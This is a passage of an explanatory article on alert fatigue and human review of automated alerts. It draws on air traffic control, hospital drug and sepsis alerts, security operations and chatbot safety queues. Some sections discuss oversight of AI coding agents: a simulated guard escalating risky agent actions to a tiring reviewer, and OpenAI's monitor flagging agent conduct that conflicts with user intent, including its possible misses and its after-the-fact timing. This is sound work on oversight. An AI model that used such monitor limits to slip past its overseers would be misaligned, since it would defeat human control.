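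One likely reason is that controllers are already watching the aircraft and don't depend on the alert for information. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed a flight path before the alert came. A controller who is already following the situation can recognize a false alert and ignore it.

Another possible reason is that many false alerts make sense to the person who gets them. Rein and colleagues give the example of two aircraft at the same height that pass just outside the five-nautical-mile limit. They are not in conflict, but many controllers would want to monitor them. An alert about such a pair is technically false but still reasonable, so it need not reduce controllers' trust in the system.

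A safety reviewer has less protection against the effects of false alarms than an air traffic controller, because she knows nothing about a conversation until the alert arrives, although she can then read it. Her situation is closer to that of controllers in the air traffic study when a conflict was harder to visualise. They complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert. Whether her false alarms are understandable depends on the scorer. A customer who writes "I'll murder the engineer if he's late again" is probably joking, but a reviewer can see why the software flagged him. She would have less patience with an alert for "You are the bomb". An operator could record the two kinds separately, because removing the silly ones might increase trust more than removing the same number of understandable ones.

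Wickens and colleagues compared existing centres rather than assigning false-alert rates at random, so other differences between the centres could have hidden an effect. Also, more than half of the alerts were true, a proportion that few safety queues would reach. That proportion can be much lower elsewhere in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centres were nuisances. But they based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so we cannot tell from their figures whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

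False alerts can also cause harm that response rates don't measure. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, studied a system in which experts judged nearly all the conflict alerts to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said their workload was heavier and 10 said they were less aware of the traffic. These are the controllers' own impressions, but they suggest that false alerts can increase a team's workload and reduce its awareness even if it keeps responding to true alerts.

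### The reviewer as a second detector

A reviewer can make the same two kinds of error as a classifier, dismissing a real threat or pursuing a harmless customer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates how well she can tell the two apart from how inclined she is to judge any case a threat. The psychologist Markus Langer and his colleagues have applied the theory to people who oversee AI systems.

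Suppose that a reviewer's impression of how dangerous each conversation is can be placed on a scale. Her impressions average 0 for harmless conversations and 2 for real threats, and in each group they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, written d′ ("d prime"), measures her ability to tell threats from harmless conversations. Her leaning toward or against acting depends on where she sets her cutoff.

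| Reviewer's cutoff | Real threats she acts on | Harmless conversations she acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |

Her ability is the same in every row. An operator who knows both percentages can check this with the formula

d′ = z(share of threats acted on) − z(share of harmless conversations acted on)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the middle row, this is 0.5 − (−1.5), or 2.

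If the reviewer moved her cutoff from 1.0 to 1.5, she would wrongly dismiss about five of the 16 incidents in the invented month instead of two or three, and pursue about six harmless customers instead of 13. She would recognise threats as well as before but want more evidence before acting. Clearer instructions about when to act would probably help more than a course on recognising threats, which a manager who saw only the extra misses might mistakenly choose. If d′ itself were low, she might need training or more context, such as the customer's earlier messages.

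### Why people miss rare targets

People can shift their cutoff when targets are rare, even if nobody has changed the instructions. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), people searched for tools among other objects in images that imitated X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

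*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present. Their cutoff shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not reliably differ from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can happen when journals favour striking findings. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

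Some shift is reasonable if every mistake counts equally. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best cutoff is

cutoff = d′/2 + ln(harmless alerts per real one / cost ratio) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and the cost ratio is how many times worse it is to dismiss a threat than to pursue a harmless customer. If 1% of alerts are real, there are 99 harmless ones for each threat. With a cost ratio of 1, her best cutoff is 3.3, and she would act on only about 10% of threats. With a cost ratio of 100, her best cutoff is back at 1.0, and she would act on 84%. A reviewer who tries simply to be right as often as possible will therefore dismiss far too many threats.

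In the million-conversation example, reviewers could find fewer incidents at the looser threshold because a smaller share of its alerts are real. That share is 0.9%, about as low as in the rare condition of the baggage experiment, compared with 7.4% at the stricter threshold. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 30% of the incidents flagged at the looser threshold, they would find 66 or 67 of the 95. If they dismissed 15% at the stricter one, they would find 68 of the 80. With the looser threshold, the operator would therefore employ 113 reviewers instead of 12 and find slightly fewer incidents. These dismissal rates are invented, and reading a conversation differs from glancing at an image, but an operator who compares thresholds only on the classifier's sensitivity would overlook this possibility.

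Some kinds of incident can be very rare even in a queue with many real incidents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. A reviewer who handles self-harm alerts every day could similarly fail to recognise the one customer a year who is planning an attack.

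### Feedback can push reviewers either way

Whether people miss more targets when targets are rare seems to depend heavily on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who were told after each trial whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were rare, and gave up searching sooner. For the 98 people who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but it made them report more Ts that weren't there.

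The second pattern resembles a finding that people may stretch a category when examples of it become rare and nobody corrects their answers. In one experiment, people who saw fewer blue dots began to call purple ones blue. Feedback apparently prevents this by showing people that examples really are rare, but it can then make them too ready to say that something isn't an example. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions, found the same difference between people with and without feedback, although the stretching was too weak to be statistically reliable.

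Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity of targets shifted people's cutoff further when they got feedback after every trial than when they got none. They warn that laboratory studies with such feedback may therefore overestimate how much people miss in real searches. Safety reviewers rarely find out whether a dismissal was right. With no feedback at all, they might instead begin to count ordinary rudeness as a threat because they see so few real threats.

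Reviewers probably hear about false alarms more often than about real threats they dismissed, though. If the broadband reviewer rings the customer and learns that the thing by the door is a faulty router, she knows the alert was a false alarm. If she dismisses the message and the customer has a bat but decides not to use it, she hears nothing. After a few months, her experience would consist mostly of unnecessary phone calls, which might make her more likely to dismiss alerts. This is an inference from how the job works, and the experiments did not test this kind of feedback.

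Feedback can also correct the reluctance to report rare targets if it is designed to. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched for rare targets without feedback, with short bursts of trials in between that had frequent targets and full feedback. People became more willing to report a target, and stayed so when targets were rare again. An operator could try this by giving reviewers a short daily set of past conversations, many of them known threats, with feedback on their answers. But in a mammogram-screening task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one.

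Simply telling reviewers how they did after every alert is unlikely to help. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity documents, found that security professionals also missed rare fakes, and that feedback did not solve the problem. Such feedback would also be impossible in real screening, according to the paper, because a human screener would not be needed if somebody already knew the right answer.

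### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Managers who worry about inattention often know only the share of cases in which people gave the usual answer. This problem is familiar with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps, and a user who approves nearly every request appears to have stopped reading them.

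A user's approval rate mostly reflects how rare dangerous requests are. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous, a careful user who refuses exactly those 10 approves 99% of requests. A careless user who refuses 10 at random also approves 99%, but stops an average of only 0.1 dangerous requests. A user who approves everything has a rate of 100%, just one percentage point higher.

If 84 of 100 alerts in a safety queue are false, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will dismiss 84 of them. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief, so the controllers may also have had no reason to act.

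Response times are a little more informative. Half a second is too short to read a long command, so an approval that quick suggests that the user did not read it. But the user may have asked for that step a moment earlier and been expecting the request, much as controllers often know about a conflict before the alert. A rise in approvals over several months is also ambiguous, because the user may have become careless, the agent may have improved, or the user may have changed the settings so that the agent asks about different things.

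To measure attention, an operator needs to give people cases with known answers, including some dangerous ones, and count how many of each kind they approve. In the permission example, the careful user refuses all 10 dangerous requests, while the careless one refuses about 1% of them. With only 10 dangerous cases, the estimate would still be rough.

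## How alert volume affects review

A team can stop fewer incidents when a threshold raises more alerts, because the team has limited hours and its attention may fade. In the million-conversation example, where 100 conversations a day are incidents, the looser threshold raises 10,094 alerts a day and the stricter one about 1,080. If each review takes five minutes instead of four because reviewers also record a reason for each decision, the looser threshold requires about 841 hours of review a day and the stricter one about 90.

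### From alerts raised to incidents handled

When few alerts are real, reviewers may dismiss a larger share of the real ones, much as people searching images miss targets more often when targets are rare. Suppose reviewers act correctly on half of the real alerts at the looser threshold and on 90% at the stricter one.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review a day | 841 | 90 |
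| Incidents that raise an alert | 95 | 80 |
| Share handled correctly (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Incidents handled | 47 or 48 | 72 |
| Incidents lost to misses and reviewer misses | 52 or 53 | 28 |

The success rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If reviewers handle 72 incidents correctly under the stricter threshold, the looser one does better only if they act correctly on more than 72 of its 95 real alerts, or about 76%.

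The table also assumes that the operator has 841 hours a day for review. With only 90 hours, the team could read 1,080 of the 10,094 alerts. If it read them in order of arrival, it would open about 10 of the 95 real ones. If it read the highest-scoring alerts first, it would open the same 1,080 that the stricter threshold raises, including 80 real ones. A loose threshold therefore does much less harm when a team reads alerts in order of score than when it reads them in order of arrival.

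In the second kind of team, the backlog grows by about 9,000 alerts a day. After a week it would reach about 63,000, and a new alert would wait about 58 days for review. That would be too late for an alert about a threat to an engineer who is due at work at nine the next morning.

Alerts start to queue well before reviewers are fully busy. A reviewer who averages five minutes per alert can handle 12 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as five minutes times the fraction of time she is busy, divided by the fraction she is free. With six alerts an hour, she is busy half the time and the average wait is five minutes. With 10.8 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time and the wait is 45 minutes. At 95%, it is 95 minutes. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same workload per reviewer, but an operator who hires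 just enough people for the average day should still expect long queues.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how a reviewer's fatigue could change the best number of cases to send her. The cases were 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying code. A guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, then either let it go ahead or escalated it to a person. Turan chose many hard cases and judged that 83 of the 125 needed at least a person's approval.

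The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, which is a set number of reviews. Each review after that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 60% at her 45th review and 20% from her 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
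|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard lets dangerous actions through without review when it escalates too little. Escalating too much is also unsafe, because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention and she approves dangerous ones.

The paper states that Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. The result depends on that assumption, because if the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let no danger through. The model also includes no breaks for her to recover. A gentler decline, or a rest after every 25 reviews, would raise the best escalation rate.

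The 64% to 72% range is a poor target for a safety queue because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 let through 39% of the danger even when the guard escalated everything, slightly less than the 42% that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let through at the best escalation rate. If real reviewers tire similarly, more staff or more breaks could help as much as a better threshold.

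### Repeated reminders in New York clinics

Most evidence about real people comes from hospitals and clinics, where software alerts staff to risky prescriptions and overdue care. When staff ignore these alerts, researchers often blame alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts or respond to fewer of them after receiving many, most of them unhelpful. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two explanations covered by this term. People may have too much information to sort through at once, or they may grow used to an alert over time.

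To separate the two, they studied records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of all reminders repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in that share. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so heavy workload itself was apparently not the problem.

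A rough calculation from these figures suggests that an extra reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would cut the acceptance rate to 14%, so the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than with three. The result resembles the pattern in Turan's simulation, but the calculation starts from actual behaviour. It assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians cannot establish. Patients with more illnesses generate more reminders and leave less time for each one. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for this, but probably not perfectly.

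They found no sign that people grew used to alerts. Responses to six newly launched reminders did not decline over the following months. In an earlier study that they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation.

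Other evidence on volume is just as mixed. An influential review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, meaning that they prescribed the drug despite the alert. But *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts in three years for drugs that can harm the kidneys overrode 90.5% of those alerts, while the rest averaged 70%.

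Fatigue could explain that gap, but the overrides could also be causing some of the alerts. If a doctor overrides an alert and keeps the patient on the drug, the prescribing software may show the same alert at the next prescription. Twenty alerts in three years is also a small number, unless one counts all the other alerts these doctors received.

The timing and relevance of alerts also affect how people respond to them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The broadband company's operations team, which handles alerts between other duties, may react in the same way. A full-time safety reviewer has no other task to interrupt, so the clinic findings probably apply to her less strongly. The finding on repeats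 should still be useful to her employer, which can remove many of them by grouping flags from the same conversation.

### Why an override is not always an error

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which hospital clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of drug alerts. But experts who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons for overriding were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

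Doctors sometimes override an alert but still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions. In 33% of overrides the doctor gave the reason "will monitor as recommended", and in another 27% the doctor said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If the doctors did what they said, they followed the alert's advice in about three-fifths of the overrides. They may instead have picked whichever reason cleared the screen fastest.

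*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows the effect of prior knowledge especially clearly. The alerts warn that a patient's genes may make certain painkillers riskier. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had used such painkillers before, but about 96% when the patient had not. Prescribers were evidently distinguishing between the two situations instead of dismissing every alert, although a drug that a patient has tolerated so far can still do harm later.

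Other overrides are mistakes. In the kidney study, reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a better result for drug interactions, with 338 of 496 appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. The other 158 exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, only five looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase.

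The override rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose two hospitals each override 90 of every 100 alerts. If 85% of the overrides are appropriate at one and 30% at the other, the first wrongly overrides about 14 alerts and the second 63. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns managers not to equate overriding with fatigue or unsafe care. An operator likewise needs someone to reread a sample of dismissed conversations to learn whether its reviewers were wrong to dismiss them.

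### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts are a closer parallel to safety alerts about conversations. Software repeatedly scores patients for sepsis, a rare and life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold. Two systems used in American hospitals have had very different results.

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its precision 12%, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Staff would have to assess about eight patients for each one with sepsis. (The study first gave this number as 15, which *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected.)

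MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic's sepsis model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients but identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. A correct alert can be of little use if the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis. Epic's own figures were much better, partly because the company defined cases differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise for judging when sepsis began.

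TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, did better on several measures. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, or about 7 per 100 encounters. Staff recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. At the hospital that the paper covers in detail, the software sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, a change that staff had requested.

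Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The comparison was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. For instance, staff who confirmed alerts promptly may also have given better care in general.

TREWS's fewer and more accurate alerts may be only part of the reason its users stayed attentive while Epic's did not. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. It also lists differences in training data, the definition of sepsis and support from the hospitals, and it gives much of the credit for TREWS to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. The precision figures are not directly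 comparable, because clinicians confirmed the TREWS cases while researchers applied fixed criteria to Epic's.

Epic has since replaced the model, though more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. With thresholds set for 60% sensitivity, precision ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The threshold needed to reach this sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a single threshold would have produced very different numbers of misses and false alarms across the four systems.

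The improvement looks smaller to the person receiving alerts. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. If every high score raised an alert, staff would have to manage or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap elsewhere, with precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per score, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. An operator that scores every message in a conversation should likewise check whether a supplier's precision figure is per message or per conversation.

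In the four-system study, silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. The study did not test whether the new model saves lives. Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts in general do, despite their false alarms. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where an alert system was in use. Hospitals often improve other parts of their sepsis care when they introduce alerts, so the alerts may explain only part of the lower risk.

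### Reviewers who gave up on their alerts

Computer-security teams get a far smaller share of real alerts than hospital staff do. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large team where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At five minutes per alert, the team would spend about 833 hours reading alerts for each one that was.

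Analysts who get more alerts than they can review take shortcuts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the software's severity scores. Each shortcut is reasonable for someone with a full queue, but each leaves some alerts that nobody has really judged.

Their survey covers 119 publications and treats 87 as core studies. Only a few of these tested a system on a working team's alerts, and most used public datasets or simulations. The survey defines alert fatigue partly as a fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift, which is close to what Turan assumed. Its evidence for that fall is analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners. A 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues, *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*, covers some of the same literature but organises it by how people and software divide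 the work. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce alerts but have done rather little to measure how too many alerts affect the people who read them.

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors health data, such as case counts and hospital admissions, for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's statistical alerts ran to tens of thousands a day, and that reviewers abandoned them. They inspected the data by hand instead, choosing where to look by intuition or by what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in measures that did not appear first on the screen.

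Besides the volume of alerts, reviewers had two other problems. When the alerts seemed uninteresting, they could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set. Every alert also looked equally important, so they had no way to decide when to stop reading. A safety reviewer could face the same problems. If she gave up on the queue and searched conversations for words that had mattered in past cases, she would probably find similar incidents and miss unfamiliar ones.

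Delphi replaced its thresholds with a ranking. The software now scores how far each figure departs from what reviewers would expect, and they read from the top until the items no longer seem worth their time. Joshi and colleagues claim that this made reviewers 54 times as fast over a three-month trial. They seem to be comparing it with a period when reviewers mostly inspected data by hand, so the result may not show how ranking would compare with well-chosen thresholds. The group had only three data reviewers, and the people who built the system also evaluated it. Their explanation of why reviewers stopped using the old alerts seems more reliable than their estimate of the speedup.

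### Machine triage before human review

An operator can also put more software between the classifier and the reviewer, such as the second classifier in the threshold example. Ndichu and colleagues group such systems by function. Some remove alerts that are probably false, others sort the remaining alerts by urgency or combine related alerts into one case, and language models can summarise a case for the reviewer.

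A reviewer with time to spare may still reach an alert that software has sorted too low, but no reviewer will see one that it has removed. A poor summary can do as much harm as removal when the reviewer reads nothing else. In the broadband case, the summary "customer confirms he will be ready for the engineer" would be accurate but would leave out the thing by the door.

Removing alerts before human review can still be worthwhile. Suppose a language model rereads the 10,094 alerts from the looser threshold and passes on 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false alarms. Reviewers would get about 1,085 alerts, including 85 or 86 incidents, and would need 90 hours to review them. If they acted correctly on 90% of those incidents, they would handle 77, compared with 72 at the stricter threshold without triage. The model would have to pass on at least 85% of the real alerts for reviewers to handle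 more incidents than at the stricter threshold.

That figure is hard to check. In this example the triage model would discard about 9,000 alerts a day, and only nine or ten of them would be real. Operators would see the queue shrink by almost nine-tenths on the first day, but the real alerts it discarded would be scattered among thousands of harmless conversations. Without further tests, they could mistake a filter that discards nearly everything for an excellent one. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters at the same miss rate, testing them on alerts that came after their training data, and reporting how their performance declines over time.

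Triage software might also add the broadband customer's two missed appointments to the alert. This would save the reviewer the time of looking them up, but she still would not know whether he has a router or a bat.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses machine triage on a very large scale to check the agents that write code for its own staff. After each session, a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agent's actions and reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intentions or the company's security and compliance rules. It sends suspicious cases to people.

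Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff who were provoking bad behaviour to test the system.

Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 records, or about seven a day. A reviewer could spend an hour on each and finish within a working day. At least for these alerts, OpenAI has avoided the volume problem that the hospitals and the public-health team had.

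The alert counts do not show how many incidents the monitor missed. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers confirmed 200 of the 1,000 alerts as real incidents. The monitor's sensitivity would be 95% if there were 210 incidents in all and 10% if there were 2,000, but the counts would be the same in both cases. There were no alerts at the highest level, which could mean either that no incident was that serious or that the monitor failed to recognise one that was.

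The staff tests could provide part of the answer. OpenAI could use them to calculate the monitor's sensitivity to the kinds of behaviour that staff thought to provoke, but it would need to count every test, including those that raised no alert. To calculate the monitor's precision in ordinary use, it would need to exclude the test cases from the 1,000 alerts and have the reviewers' verdicts on the rest.

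Operators of public chatbots may not have a similarly short queue. OpenAI's monitor checks coding agents working for known employees, and it can compare an agent's actions with what the employee asked for. A guard classifier that screens a stranger's message about an engineer's visit usually has nothing comparable to check it against. OpenAI's monitor also checks sessions only after they end, so even a correct alert may come too late to stop the action that triggered it.

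## What the alert shows and how urgently it interrupts

A reviewer with a short queue can still make a poor decision if the alert shows her the wrong things. Suppose the broadband company's alert lists the rule (threats of violence), the score (0.83), the flagged message, the account's history (two flags this year), a suggested action (cancel the visit) and a deadline (review within an hour). Each item can help her, but she could also misread it.

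### The parts of an alert

Naming the rule in the alert tells the reviewer what to check for. An alert marked only "policy violation" could be about swearing or an attack, and she would have to work out which. But a named rule can also narrow her reading too much. If the customer had added that he wouldn't need broadband after tomorrow, a reviewer checking for threats to the engineer might not think of suicide.

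The score helps the reviewer choose what to open first, but she may read 0.83 as an 83% chance of a threat when the real chance is far lower. The company could instead show her how often similar alerts were real, such as "9 of the last 60 alerts in this range were real". That is harder to misread, though it may tempt her to skip most of them. The classifier also computes the score from the same message she is about to read, so if she finds the message worrying and then worries more because the score is high, she is partly counting the same words twice.

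The reviewer needs to see the conversation around the flagged message. A customer's promise to be ready for the engineer sounds helpful on its own, but it sounds angry after two missed appointments, and it becomes urgent if the visit is at nine the next morning. Angry customers are often sarcastic, though, so the extra context also makes a joke more plausible. Highlighting can influence her as well, because a phrase like "waiting by the door" looks more sinister in red.

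Two earlier flags could mean that the customer is becoming more threatening, or just that he writes a lot. The alert should therefore show how many messages he has sent and what reviewers decided about the flags. But if a reviewer dismissed both flags in a hurry, the history will make the customer look harmless even if he isn't.

A suggested action helps staff who rarely deal with threats, but only if they can carry it out. Suggesting "Cancel the visit" is little use when nobody on duty has the authority to cancel it. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009), a hospital safety column, doctors will probably ignore an alert if following it takes more than a few clicks. Safety reviewers are likely to do the same, and a tired reviewer has a reason to dismiss an alert if dismissing it takes one click and escalating it means filling in a form.

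An alert can show both the team's own target ("review within an hour") and the time when somebody could get hurt ("engineer due at nine tomorrow"). If every alert has the same one-hour target, only the time of the visit helps the reviewer decide what to read first. Software can safely copy that time from the booking system, but guessing it from the message is riskier, because a customer who writes "tomorrow" at ten past midnight may mean later that same day.

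### Severity tiers in two hospitals

An operator can also vary how urgently an alert interrupts, from making a phone call to adding the alert to a queue. Most of the evidence on these levels of urgency comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts from two teaching hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity.

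| | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Share accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Share accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Share accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence because the most severe alerts were a "hard stop" that kept the doctor from continuing with the order, according to Patient Safety Solutions. They were also only 0.2% of the alerts, or about 64 in the year. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, but the hospital with tiers required doctors to act on them, whereas doctors at the other hospital could carry on without interruption. The higher acceptance could therefore come from the interruption, the severity label or both. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, since Paterno and colleagues worked from existing logs.

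Doctors whose alerts were not tiered still accepted 34% of the most severe ones, compared with 10% of all alerts, so they evidently recognised some of the danger themselves. But they dismissed about two-thirds of the most severe alerts, which is a strong argument for making those alerts hard to ignore.

The broadband company could build its own hard stop by suspending the engineer's visit until a reviewer records a decision. This would protect the engineer even if nobody opened the alert in time. But harmless customers would also lose their appointments, so the company should probably use the hard stop for only a few alerts.

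The operator still has to decide which alerts belong in which tier. For drug alerts, *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels to use. Its experts thought that severity should depend on the risks and benefits for the patient, but the companies that supply the ratings have information only about the drugs. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk.

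The supplier of a guard classifier has the same problem, because it does not know that an engineer is due to visit at nine. A message scoring 0.60 the day before a home visit may deserve a phone call more than one scoring 0.95 with no identifiable target. The expert's point about alternatives also applies, since a company that can easily send two engineers should do so on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police.

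### When too many alerts are urgent

Suppose 1,080 alerts are waiting when 12 reviewers start work, and each review takes four minutes. If 54 of the alerts are in the top tier, the team can review them all in 18 minutes. If 540 are, it will take three hours, which is too long for the tier to be much help to someone in immediate danger.

A large hospital in Leuven, Belgium, had 38,409 alerts in its top tier, "very severe", over two years, or about 53 a day, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022). Doctors had to type a reason and enter a password to override one of these alerts, but they still overrode 88.2% of them.

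Doctors were mostly right to override the alerts. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and took no action on 96.8%. About half of the alerts concerned two kinds of anticoagulant, drugs that prevent blood clots. The software looked for both drugs within seven days of each other, so it often raised an alert when a doctor was switching a patient from one to the other.

The hospital couldn't just delete this alert, though, because 88 of the 8,159 overrides that pharmacists reviewed involved patients who really were on both drugs. Of the doctors surveyed, 56 named it the least useful alert and 53 the most useful. Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend a different time window for each pair of drugs, and alerts that take account of the patient's test results.

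An operator with too many alerts in the top tier should look for the rule that triggers most of them. If half of the urgent threat alerts come from customers who say they want to "kill" their router, correcting that rule will help more than making reviewers type a longer explanation.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

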